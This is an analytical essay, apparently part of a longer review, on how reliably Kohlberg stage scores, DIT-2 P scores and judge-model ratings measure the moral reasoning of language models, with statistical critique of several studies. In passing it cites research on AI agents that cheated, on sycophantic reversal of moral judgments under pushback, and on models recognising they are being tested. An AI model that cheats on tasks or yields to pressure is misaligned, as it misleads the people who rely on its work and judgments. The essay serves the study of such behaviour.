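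The paper doesn't report the temperature, or whether the researchers used the chatbots through their websites or an API. If the chatbots ran at different temperatures, the differences in consistency may come from those settings. The paper also doesn't say whether each run started in a new conversation. If earlier rankings were still in the conversation, a chatbot may have repeated them, which would make the standard deviations too small.

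### Problems with the published figures

According to the paper's text, ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher on personal interest than both versions of Claude. But in the table it has the lowest score of the four, and it is also lower in the paper's significance tests. The text appears to have the direction reversed.

Two of the standard deviations can't be right if the researchers ran the test ten times and every run produced a whole-number P score. Take Claude 4.1, with a mean of 57.6, and let $d_i$ be the distance of each run's score from 57. The ten distances must add up to 6, and the standard deviation is

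$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum d_i^2 - 3.6}{9}}.$$

The squared distances must add up to an even whole number, because the distances themselves add up to an even number. A sum of 14 gives a standard deviation of 1.07 and a sum of 16 gives 1.17, so the published 1.14 is impossible. For ChatGPT 5, the nearest possible values are 1.23 and 1.32, but the paper reports 1.30. Dividing by 10 instead of 9, as some software does, doesn't produce either published figure.

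All four P-score standard deviations could come from five whole-number scores per chatbot. Several of the significance tests also fit five runs better than ten. For example, the paper doesn't mark the 5.4-point gap between Claude 4 and ChatGPT 4o on maintaining norms as significant, although it easily would have been with ten runs each.

But averaging five runs can't fully explain the score of 63.0, because a complete five-dilemma test yields only even P scores, and five even numbers can't average to that. The researchers may have scored or rounded the answers in a way the paper doesn't describe.

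The figures are still a useful rough guide, since an error of this kind is unlikely to turn a spread of 15 points into one of 1 or 2. But five runs are too few to measure the spread precisely. With five normally distributed scores, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. For Claude 4, the interval is roughly 0.8 to 4 points, too wide to show that it was steadier than ChatGPT 4o.

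### Small variation on one prompt

Repeating a prompt measures how consistently a model answers that prompt. The imaginary respondent who always ranks statements 1, 3, 5 and 7 would have a standard deviation of zero, and however many runs used the same order of statements, they would not show that its choices depend on position.

Averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of the score on one version of the test, but it doesn't remove the effect of that version's statement order. If ChatGPT 4o's runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.88, the average of ten runs has a chance error of 2.88/√10, or about 0.9 points. But if the order of the statements raises every run by 6 points, it raises the average by 6 points too.

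Han and Chua repeated the test with one wording and don't mention reordering the statements. Their small standard deviations therefore don't conflict with the wide spread that Tanmay and colleagues found when they reordered the items at temperature 0, which keeps chance variation low. A study that varied the order and repeated the test on the same model could compare the two sources of variation directly.

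### Scores before and after an update

Three pairs of DIT scores compare successive versions of a chatbot:

| Update | Earlier version | Later version | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2022 to July 2023 | 56.44 | 51.55 | −4.9 | Eight dilemmas, 48 orderings each |
| ChatGPT 4o to ChatGPT 5 | 59.4 | 63.8 | +4.4 | DIT-2, repeated runs of one version |
| Claude 4 to Claude 4.1 | 63.0 | 57.6 | −5.4 | DIT-2, repeated runs of one version |

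The changes are similar in size but go in different directions, so newer versions don't consistently score higher or lower. All three changes are smaller than GPT-4's 13-point drop from English to Hindi.

Chance variation between runs can't easily explain the fall from Claude 4 to Claude 4.1. The difference is 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 for ten runs each and about 0.8 for five. The rise from ChatGPT 4o to ChatGPT 5 is less certain because ChatGPT 4o varied more. The standard error of that rise is 1.0 for ten runs each and 1.4 for five. With five runs, the rise would no longer be significant after correction for the six comparisons among the four chatbots.

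These calculations cover only the differences between runs of one fixed test. An update can also change how a model responds to the order of the statements. In Huang's study of yes-no questions, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the last option to different degrees when extended reasoning was off. If Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 also respond differently to order, part of the 5.4-point difference between them may come from where the DIT-2 places its post-conventional statements, and that part might disappear or reverse in another order.

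The 2022–2023 comparison is less affected by this because it averages over eight statement orders. Suppose again that a score on one dilemma varies with a standard deviation of 15 points from order to order. Each version's average over eight dilemmas and eight orders then has a standard error of 1.9 points, and the difference between the versions has a standard error of up to 2.7. The drop of 4.9 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. Both versions were given the same orders, so the error in the difference is smaller if the orders affected them alike.

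The two ChatGPT versions also differed in their verdicts. The July 2023 version favoured a particular action only on the dilemma about hiring a minority applicant, whereas the other models usually favoured one. Tanmay and colleagues connect the July version's lower P score with contested claims at the time that ChatGPT was getting worse. But a P score can also fall because a model's priorities have changed, without any loss of ability.

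The companion scores give some idea of where the weight went. From Claude 4 to Claude 4.1, maintaining norms gained 3.6 points and personal interest gained 1.8, so two thirds of the lost weight went to statements about law and established roles. Nearly all the weight ChatGPT 5 gained came from personal-interest statements, and its maintaining-norms score was almost the same as ChatGPT 4o's. The two updates therefore differed both in direction and in which companion score changed most.

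The model names don't fully identify which models the study compared. Anthropic released Claude 4 in two sizes, Opus and Sonnet, but version 4.1 only as Opus. If the researchers used Sonnet 4, the 5.4-point fall is a difference between a smaller model and a larger one rather than the effect of an update. ChatGPT 5 can pass a question either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length, so its score may combine answers from both. A model can also change while its name stays the same, which may be why GPT-4o answered one of Himmelreich's trolley prompts so differently nine days apart.

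### Explanations for the changes

Han and Chua attribute Claude 4's consistency to a relatively stable architecture and less frequent "alignment interventions", meaning training that moves a model's behaviour towards what its developer wants. They suggest that more frequent interventions may have constrained Claude 4.1's reasoning. They attribute ChatGPT 4o's greater variation to "more dynamic alignment layers", and ChatGPT 5's higher scores to a better architecture and more training data.

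They had no access to the training of these models and didn't test any of the explanations. The works they cite on consistency appear, from their titles, to be about detecting hallucinations, software development and medical documents. They cite the companies' own release pages for the updates. Research on whether a model writes consistent medical notes might suggest a hypothesis about moral rankings, but it can't show how often Anthropic adjusted Claude 4.

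The explanation for Claude also fits the P scores poorly. If frequent adjustments make a model less consistent, Claude 4.1's P score should have varied more than Claude 4's, but it varied slightly less. Its other three scores did vary more, as expected, but there were too few runs to tell whether the explanation is correct. A higher temperature could produce the same pattern without any difference in training.

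A developer could test these ideas by saving copies of a model before and after each round of alignment training and giving every copy the DIT-2 at the same temperature, with several statement orders and many runs of each order. Outside researchers can run a similar test on open models when the developer publishes the versions from before and after that training. For Claude and ChatGPT, researchers can compare dated versions through the API while the companies keep the old ones available, but they can't tell which part of the training caused a difference.

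## Written answers scored by another model

A free-form answer to a dilemma has no scoring key like the DIT's, so a scorer has to judge its stage. When the answer comes from a language model, the scorer is often a second language model, called a judge model. The published stage then depends partly on which judge model the tester used and how they instructed it.

### From a dilemma to a label

The tester gives a model the Heinz dilemma and asks what Heinz should do and why, and the model writes a few hundred words in response. The tester pastes this answer into a new prompt and asks another model, the judge, to assign it a stage from 1 to 6. The tester repeats this for every answer and averages the stages.

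Suppose the model writes, "Heinz should steal the drug. Any loving husband would feel bound to try, and a just society would never rank a druggist's profit above a life." The first reason belongs to Stage 3 and the second to Stage 5, but the judge model has to give the whole answer a single stage score.

Studies use different rules to score answers that mix stages. In *Sociomoral Reasoning Skills during Childhood*, two trained assistants scored children's spoken reasons on a five-stage scale. They gave a half stage to answers that mixed neighbouring stages, and the highest stage to answers that mixed more distant ones. Jiang and colleagues told their raters to choose the level of the dominant reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* used three judge models and a different five-point scale, and took the lowest category whenever the judges disagreed. The answer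 about Heinz scores 5 if the highest stage counts and 3 if the lowest does. The choice of rule matters more for models than for children, because chatbots tend to mention almost every consideration when they answer a dilemma.

### The manual and the follow-up questions

Kohlberg's scorers matched interview answers to criterion judgments in his manual, which are typical reasons, each assigned to a stage, rather than working from a short description of the six stages. Experienced scorers can apply the manual consistently. In *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, a brain-imaging study, two scorers reached a reliability of .88 on the standard interview and .86 on a modified one.

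But changing the scoring manual can change the result. Rupp (1996), in *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, scored interviews with 70 high school students using the 1979 edition of the manual, then scored the same transcripts several years later using the 1987 edition. The two sets of scores correlated at .73, but 48 per cent of the students were assigned a different level the second time. Some of this may reflect a change in how Rupp scored over those years. Rewriting a judge model's instructions is similar to changing the manual, and a tester can do it in a minute.

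A detailed codebook also helps scorers agree. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models behave when a user pushes them, three people coded conversations. Their agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, after one person ruled on the disputed cases. According to the study, the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were.

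Follow-up questions help when a reason, such as an appeal to a right to life, could belong to either of two stages. The interviewer can ask where that right comes from and whether it would still exist if the law denied it. Weber (1991), in *Adapting Kohlberg to Enhance the Assessment of Managers’ Moral Reasoning*, kept the probing questions in a simplified version that managers could answer in writing, so a written format can include them.

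No study of models seems to have used follow-up questions this way to assign a stage. The closest is *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025), which gave five dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. When a model avoided choosing, the researchers pressed it for a decision, whereas Kohlberg's interviewers pressed for a clearer reason. To get the stages, they asked each model to estimate what percentage of its difficult moral decisions belonged to each one. They warn that a high estimate may show only that a model is fluent in the language of rights, or that it describes itself in idealised terms.

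Follow-up questions could introduce new errors if the model takes them as criticism. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, using follow-up prompts that contradicted their first moral judgments. Accuracy fell for every model on one set of test cases but often rose on the other. Neuman and colleagues found that their models usually defended a choice when challenged. A neutral question such as "Why does that matter?" would carry less risk than a contradiction.

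Asking several questions in one conversation seems to have little effect on scores. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, first together in one chat and then separately. The largest average shift on any question was 0.39 points, and no model's scores moved consistently in one direction.

### Thirteen models and six dilemmas

The most detailed study of stages in written answers is *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* by Kasat, Singh and colleagues. They tested 13 models on six dilemmas. The models, all released in 2025 or earlier, included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The dilemmas were the Heinz dilemma, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, a theft of food and a broken promise.

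The team used three prompts for each dilemma. One asked directly for a response, one told the model to reason step by step, and one told it to answer as a moral philosopher. With three answers per prompt, the design yields 702 answers (the paper says more than 600). A judge model gave each answer a stage, a confidence score and an explanation, and recorded a second stage for borderline cases. The team used three judges: GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.

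The judges placed 86 per cent of the answers at Stages 5 and 6. The averages moved as follows:

| What changed | Lowest average | Highest average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.00 (Qwen3-32B) | 6.00 (Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning) | 1.00 |
| Prompt | 5.20 (direct) | 5.61 (moral philosopher) | 0.41 |
| Dilemma | 5.28 (stolen food) | 5.61 (trolley) | 0.33 |
| Judge | 5.35 (Llama-3) | 5.47 (Claude Sonnet) | 0.12 |

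The step-by-step prompt averaged 5.48. Kasat and colleagues conclude that prompting has no significant effect on the stage, that models respond almost identically to different dilemmas, and that the judges agree, but the figures don't fully support any of these conclusions.

### Averages that should match

Every model in this study received the same dilemmas under the same prompts. The average over models should therefore equal the average over prompts and the average over dilemmas. The published figures give 5.38, 5.43 and 5.44, which are close but too far apart for rounding to explain. The pooled stage shares give a much lower figure:

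$$0.01\cdot 2 + 0.03\cdot 3 + 0.10\cdot 4 + 0.55\cdot 5 + 0.31\cdot 6 = 5.12.$$

All 13 model averages are multiples of 1/18 (5.17 is 5 and 3/18, and 5.28 is 5 and 5/18). This fits 18 labels per model, one for each combination of dilemma and prompt, rather than the 54 that three answers per combination would produce. The team presumably combined the three answers or used only one of them. The paper doesn't report how often repeated answers to the same prompt received different stages, so it can't be used to estimate variation between runs.

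A separate chart of the stages by model shows Stage 4 only for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, at 11 per cent each, and no lower stages. Together with the model averages, it implies these totals:

| Stage | Pooled table | Implied by the figures for each model | "Typical human" in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 0% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | about 50% |
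| 5 | 55% | 58% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 40% | about 5% |

So the post-conventional share is either 86 or 98 per cent. Taking the most common label among three answers could remove some scattered low labels. It would normally shrink the Stage 6 share too, but that share is higher in the second set of figures.

The human baseline is also weak. The paper cites the Moral Machine experiment as a source for it, alongside the wider literature, but that experiment recorded people's choices, not their reasons, so it can't show how people are distributed across the stages. The models probably do sound more post-conventional than most adults, since Kohlberg's interviewers found so little Stage 5 reasoning, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

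### The effect of the moral philosopher

Kasat and colleagues conclude that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out", based on a Friedman test of the prompts with a p-value of .15. The test ranks the three prompts within each model and ignores how large the gaps are. With 13 models, it can easily miss a real effect, so this result is not evidence that prompts have no effect.

The shift from 5.20 to 5.61 is two fifths of the range between models. Excluding the highest- and lowest-scoring models, 11 models score between 5.17 and 5.67, and the shift is four fifths of that range. A tester who used the philosopher prompt for one model and the direct prompt for another could reverse most of the rankings in the paper.

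The paper's standard deviations, 0.38 for the direct prompt and 0.29 for the philosopher prompt, also suggest a real effect. Whole-number labels with an average of 5.61 can't have a standard deviation below 0.49, so these figures must be spreads among averages, most likely those of the 13 models. In that case the shift is at least 2.2 standard errors, and about 3 if a model's scores under the two prompts are uncorrelated.

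If nearly all the labels are 5 or 6, an average of 5.20 means that about one answer in five was at Stage 6, and 5.61 means about three in five. Telling the model to be a philosopher would then have roughly tripled the Stage 6 answers. But if the judges had counted Stage 6 answers as Stage 5, as Kohlberg's own scorers eventually did, the differences between prompts, dilemmas and models would have almost disappeared. Of the 13 models, 11 would have averaged exactly 5 and the other two 4.89.

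The study therefore supports only the claim that these prompts didn't move the models out of the post-conventional level. They may well have changed the stage score. The prompts also gave the models no reason to answer at a lower level, since step-by-step reasoning and a philosopher's role both encourage a model to cite more principles. We don't know what would have happened with a persona such as a ten-year-old.

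### What an ICC above 0.90 means

The claim that models respond to every dilemma in the same way depends on an intraclass correlation. The paper's appendix treats the models as the things measured and the dilemmas as the raters. In this version, the ICC is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{models}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is what remains after allowing for differences between models and between dilemmas.

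A high ICC means that the gaps between models stay the same from one dilemma to the next, even if each model's own scores change. If one model scores 3, 4 and 5 on three dilemmas and another scores 4, 5 and 6, the ICC is 1 because the second model is always exactly one stage higher. If every model scored 5 on every dilemma, the models would be completely rigid, but the ICC would be undefined because the formula would give zero divided by zero.

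The formula also gives one value for the whole set of models, but the paper reports an ICC above 0.90 for each model and doesn't explain how it calculated these. The caption of another chart uses a different version of the ICC and describes DeepSeek V3.1's as notably low.

The evidence that the stages varied little is better, because nearly all the labels were 5 or 6. But a stage is a very coarse summary of an answer. A model could defend the theft of food by appealing to a right to subsistence and condemn a doctor's lie by appealing to the patient's right to decide, and get a 5 for both. The models' choices did depend on the dilemma, since they almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas and almost always followed it in the doctor dilemma. Kasat and colleagues write that a system with identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about them, but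 here only the labels were nearly identical.

### Three judges with similar averages

The three judges averaged 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. These averages show that no judge was much stricter than the others overall, but not that the judges agreed on individual answers, although Kasat and colleagues take them as agreement. If two judges each called a random 40 per cent of the answers Stage 6 and the rest Stage 5, both would average 5.40, but they would agree by chance on only 52 per cent of the answers.

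Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The random judges have a kappa of 0. The paper reports no kappa or other measure of agreement on individual answers.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer gets the same label. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), two judge models coded whether AI agents that had cheated described their behaviour as normal. A human coder who didn't know the judges' codes agreed with the final codes on 93.5 per cent of a sample, but kappa was only .41, because chance alone would have produced agreement on about 89 per cent. Stage labels have the same problem. If two scorers each called a random 98 per cent of the answers post-conventional, they would agree on that level about 96 per cent of the time.

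Agreement between models can also come from habits the models share. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on ethical cases and the grounds they selected. Most models' verdicts closely matched the human majority, but their grounds differed more, and the leading models agreed with one another more than the people did. A stage score is based on the grounds, so a judge that shares people's verdicts may still read their reasons differently. In Kasat and colleagues' study, each judge also scored models from its own developer. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* avoided this by having each judge code only the other models' answers. It also set its minimum kappas in advance.

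A judge model's confidence doesn't show that its scores are accurate. Kasat and colleagues report average confidence of 0.87 for answers at Stages 5 and 6 and 0.71 for those at Stages 3 and 4, and infer that the scoring is most reliable at the highest stages. But a judge could be just as confident if it mistook every polished answer for Stage 5. Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people and models labelled texts that use moral values to press a demand, and the two least accurate models gave the most consistent labels across prompts.

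Even the same judge model can score the same answer differently on repeated runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Ratings varied between runs, and because most fell within a narrow range, small inconsistencies had large effects on comparisons. Stage scores between 5 and 6 are clustered at least as closely.

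### Human scorers

Kasat and colleagues had no human scorers and recommend them for future work. Their judge models gave DeepSeek R1 only Stage 5 or 6 labels. Jiang and colleagues' results look very different. Their human raters considered nearly all of the English answers DeepSeek R1 gave in the role of a teacher conventional.

The gap can't be attributed to the scorers alone, because the dilemmas and the role also differed and the English scores in the teacher study have the problems described earlier. The amount of human reading is also hard to believe. If all nine raters read every answer in both languages and at all five temperatures, each of them read 12,320 answers, which would take about 205 hours at a minute per answer. The rating guidelines offer $2.50 for taking part. Still, one model can apparently be scored as almost entirely conventional in one study and almost entirely post-conventional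 in another, and nobody has given the same answers to both kinds of scorer to find out why.

Studies of related tasks show moderate agreement between judge models and people. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), seven models coded transcripts of people reasoning aloud. Every model agreed with the human coders significantly less than the human coders agreed with one another, but these models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now outdated.

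The closest check on moral reasons is in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). A judge model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of an argument, and three trained people did the same for a sample. The average cosine similarity between the judge's and the people's divisions was 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. High scores are easy to reach on this measure. A scorer who ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would reach 0.82 against the paper's example division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

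A tester could measure how much of the variation in stage scores comes from the judge, the model that scores the answers, by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge and its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives a judge several versions of its instructions, with a typo, an extra line break or a paraphrase, and estimates whether all versions measure the same quality. The scale is also worth varying, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' scores were closest to human scores on a scale from 0 to 5 and furthest from them on a scale from 0 to 10. No one appears to have run either test on Kohlberg's stages.

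### Learned high-stage language

Kasat and colleagues suggest that the high scores come from what they call moral ventriloquism. During alignment training, developers reward answers that human raters or other models consider ethically appropriate. Answers that mention rights, dignity and the prevention of harm tend to do well. A model may therefore learn to talk like someone at Stage 5 or 6 whenever it meets a dilemma, without the reasoning that such language normally expresses.

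The idea is plausible and fits the contrast with the DIT. When GPT-4o answered Kasat and colleagues' dilemmas in its own words, 16 of the 18 labels the judges gave it were post-conventional. In Han and Chua's runs of the DIT-2, ChatGPT 4o gave about 40 per cent of its ranking weight to statements that weren't post-conventional. A model that has learned the right phrases can use them freely in an essay, but they help less when it has to rank a list of cryptic fragments. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

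The team's own evidence on whether alignment training creates the high scores is mixed. They found a richer moral vocabulary in models with general alignment training than in Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for coding. They use the coding model as a partial control because it presumably had less training on moral questions, so it should have scored lower if alignment training creates the high scores. They write that it did, but it averaged 5.33, higher than six of the other models, including Qwen3-32B, a general model from the same series that averaged 5.00. The type of training had no significant effect on the stage overall (p = .065).

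Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards, so a model may score high simply because the scoring and the training favor the same kind of answer. The judge models also had alignment training and may respond to the same phrases. One would then expect high scores whether or not a model reasons well, so the scores can't count as evidence for either view.

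### Reasons that don't fit the choice

The team's other main evidence is "moral decoupling", in which a model gives high-stage reasons for an action that the team considers typical of a lower stage. The gap between reasons and actions was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. Across all models, reasons and actions were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

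Comparing reasons with choices is a good idea. Psychologists who work with children also score the two separately. *Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* does so partly because people may construct their reasons after making a judgment. The comparison is difficult because a stage, in Kohlberg's theory, doesn't imply a particular action. Kasat and colleagues divided the actions into breaking and following a rule, and in one of their charts, rule-breaking is the expected result of post-conventional reasoning. A model that tells a patient the truth out of respect for her right to decide would then look inconsistent, even though its reason supports its choice.

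An answer is clearly mismatched if it argues for one action but recommends another, such as "Her life matters more than his property, so Heinz must leave the drug where it is." A tester can look for such answers without assigning stages, by hiding the recommendation and asking a scorer which action the reasons support. If the scorer often picks the action the model rejected, the model's reasons don't explain its choice.

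The circularity calls for a different test, one of the judge. The tester writes answers in which the level of the reasoning and the style of the language vary independently:

| | Plain language | Elevated language |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2 reasoning | He should steal it. She might do the same for him one day. | Human dignity summons him to this act, for she will one day be called to repay it. |
| Stage 5 reasoning | He should steal it. Nobody would agree to live in a town where people die so that a shop can earn more. | A legitimate social contract must place the right to life above the right to property. |

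A judge will give both answers in each row the same stage if it scores the reasoning, and both answers in each column the same stage if it scores the vocabulary. In the second case, we could learn very little from its labels about how any model reasons. The test needs only a few dozen short answers and a trained human scorer to confirm their stages, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

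## Whether the variation is small enough for the score to describe the model

The acceptable amount of variation depends on how the score is used. A swing of five points hardly matters for judging whether a model ranks the statements better than chance, but it can reverse the order of two models that are three points apart. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, offers a way to calculate how much variation is acceptable for a particular use.

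### Four sources of variation

Suppose a tester gives the DIT to several models in several prompt variants and repeats every combination. The P score of model $m$ on variant $p$ in run $r$ is

$$X_{mpr} = \mu + M_m + P_p + (MP)_{mp} + E_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, and $M_m$ is how far model $m$ scores above or below $\mu$ on average. $P_p$ is how much variant $p$ raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction $(MP)_{mp}$ is the extra effect of variant $p$ on model $m$ alone, and $E_{mpr}$ is the chance variation between runs.

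Position bias can affect either of the two prompt terms. If all the models favour statements near the top of the list, a prompt variant that puts the post-conventional statements there raises every score. If one model favours the top and another the bottom, the same variant raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

If the four effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and each of them is a variance component. For $k$ variants with $n$ runs of each, the generalizability coefficient for ranking the models is

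$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mp}/k + \sigma^2_r/(kn)}.$$

The prompt component, $\sigma^2_p$, doesn't appear because every model was tested on the same prompt variants. A variant that adds five points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking.

In an invented example, the components are 9 for the model, 4 for the prompt, 16 for the interaction and 2 for the run, all in squared points. Models then typically differ from the average by 3 points, and a variant typically shifts one model relative to the others by 4 points. The last two columns of the table concern the level of a score, which the next part explains.

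| Design | Coefficient for ranking | Coefficient for level | Typical error in the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variant, one run | 9/27 = 0.33 | 0.29 | 4.7 points |
| One variant, ten runs | 9/25.2 = 0.36 | 0.31 | 4.5 points |
| Twelve variants, one run each | 9/10.5 = 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.4 points |

A coefficient of 0.33 means roughly that scores for the same models on two different variants would correlate at 0.33. Repeating one variant ten times barely helps, because it shrinks only the smallest component. Using twelve variants takes about the same number of runs and also shrinks the largest component. Eight variants would be enough to reach 0.80, the conventional target.

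### Ranking models and placing them

To call a model post-conventional, or to compare it with graduate students, a tester needs the level of its score and not just its rank. A variant that adds five points to every score now does matter, because it moves all the models towards the graduate band. The coefficient for level therefore includes the prompt component:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_p/k + \sigma^2_{mp}/k + \sigma^2_r/(kn)}.$$

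Variation due to the prompt also matters when someone compares scores from two papers that used different prompts, even if they only want to know which model scored higher.

The typical error is the square root of the sum of all the terms in the denominator except the model component. If a model in the example scores 58 on one run of one variant, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 49 to 67, which is wider than the graduate band of 53 to 63. With twelve variants, the interval runs from about 55 to 61, which is inside the graduate band, so the tester can place the model there.

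Precise scores can still produce a poor ranking when the models are nearly alike, because the ranking coefficient compares the error with the differences between the models. If the model component were 1 instead of 9, twelve variants would give a coefficient of only 0.40, although each score would be just as precise. A tester who finds a low coefficient should check the error in points before concluding that the test is imprecise.

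### What published scores imply

No one appears to have published variance components for moral stage scores. On other tasks, differences between models account for anywhere from almost none to about two fifths of the variance, so there is no general figure to apply to moral stage scores.

At the low end, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a score that researchers compute from a model's internal activity to tell whether it recognises that it is being tested. The method contrasts prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six of each and tried all 36 pairs on four small models of different sizes. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores, and the ranking coefficient for a single pair was 0.018. Larger models scored higher with some pairs and lower with others. An unlimited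 number of test items would have raised the coefficient only to 0.021, compared with 0.541 for an unlimited number of prompt pairs.

The variation Noël measured may reflect unusually varied prompts. Noël responds that two earlier studies with opposite results both fall within the range these prompts produced. The exact figures are less certain because they come from only four models, and the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 when Noël added two other model families.

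Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found a much larger role for the model, which explained 41 per cent of the variance in the originality of answers, while the prompt explained 36 per cent. Interactions between model and prompt can be large on ordinary benchmarks too. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues on 25 benchmark tasks. On 15 of them, the ranking of the models roughly reversed between at least one pair of paraphrased prompts.

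Two sets of DIT scores allow rough estimates for moral stages. Khandelwal and colleagues published P scores for three models in five languages (excluding Hindi, which one model couldn't complete). If we treat language as the prompt variant, an analysis of variance gives variance components of about 38 for the model, 19 for the language, and 8 for the interaction and residual error combined. The coefficient for a single language is then 0.82 for ranking but only 0.59 for level. Changing the language lowered all three models' scores in broadly the same way, so it affected their levels more than their ranking. These numbers are only illustrative because they come from just three models, which are outdated and differ greatly in ability.

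Han and Chua's scores for four newer chatbots show why a single version of the test isn't enough. The variance between the chatbots' mean P scores is 8.65, of which chance variation between runs explains less than 1. Every chatbot saw the same wording, apparently in the same order, so the analysis can't separate a general preference for post-conventional statements from a good fit between one chatbot and one order. The published scores are equally compatible with a ranking coefficient above 0.9, if the remaining variance is all due to the models, and one of about 0.35, if it divides between model and interaction in the proportions of the invented example.

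### Which variants belong in one average

The calculation assumes that all the variants measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. On the DIT, reordered lists and careful paraphrases meet these requirements, but an essay version of the Heinz dilemma doesn't, because it changes the answer format and the scoring.

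The same work separates variation that shrinks as the tester adds prompts and runs from variation that doesn't. If a tester runs everything at temperature 0, adding prompts won't show what happens at temperature 1. The tester has to repeat the study at other settings or report how sensitive the result is to them. It is best to treat languages and personas the same way. The average of a model's Hindi and English scores doesn't describe the answers that speakers of either language get.

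Testers also have to account for overlap between their prompt variants. When Noël treated the 36 prompt pairs as unrelated, the coefficient for the full design was 0.629. It fell to 0.257 when the analysis accounted for each pair sharing half its wording with ten others. The 48 prompts that Tanmay and colleagues wrote for each dilemma overlap in a similar way, since each of eight statement orders appears six times.

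Unreported technical choices can matter as much as the wording. Noël reconstructed one published method in 12 ways that all fit its description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single source. On the DIT, comparable choices include how to shorten the prompt for a weaker model and which unusable answers to discard.

### How steady people's scores are

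People's P scores also vary when they retake the test. Rest and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency, to measure how well people's scores on different stories agree. Alpha for the P score was .76 on the DIT-1 and .74 on the DIT-2. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports an alpha in the upper .70s to low .80s, and about the same reliability when people take the test twice.

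The standard error of measurement converts a reliability $r$ into points:

$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1-r}.$$

About 8 points is a fair estimate of the standard error of a P score. P scores in the 1999 sample had a standard deviation of 17.19, which gives a standard error of 17.19 × √0.24, or 8.4 points. With a reliability of .8, which is also realistic, the error is 7.7. Using a standard deviation of 15 with that reliability would lower the error to 6.7, but 15 is too small for a sample that ran from ninth graders to graduate students.

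Reliability is lower within a single age group than across all of them, because the scores are less spread out. If the error is 8.4 points in every group, reliability is about .64 among the college seniors and only .29 among the ninth graders, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10. The test is as precise for the ninth graders, but they are harder to rank because they are more alike. Models can also be alike, which would make them harder to rank for the same reason.

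A model in the invented example has an error of 4.7 points on a single variant, which is smaller than a person's. The models are still much harder to rank than people, because they typically differ from their average by only 3 points, while people in the 1999 sample differed from theirs by about 15 after removing measurement error. If the models' error were as large as a person's, the error variance would be 71 and the variance between models would still be 9, so the ranking coefficient would be 9/(9 + 71), or 0.11.

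With an error of 8 points, one sitting also can't place an individual in a band. Someone who scores 58 could plausibly have an underlying score anywhere from the low 40s to the mid 70s. Psychologists mostly avoid the problem by comparing groups, since the errors of 50 students average out to little more than a point. A model is a single respondent, so the tester has to vary the test to average out errors in a similar way.

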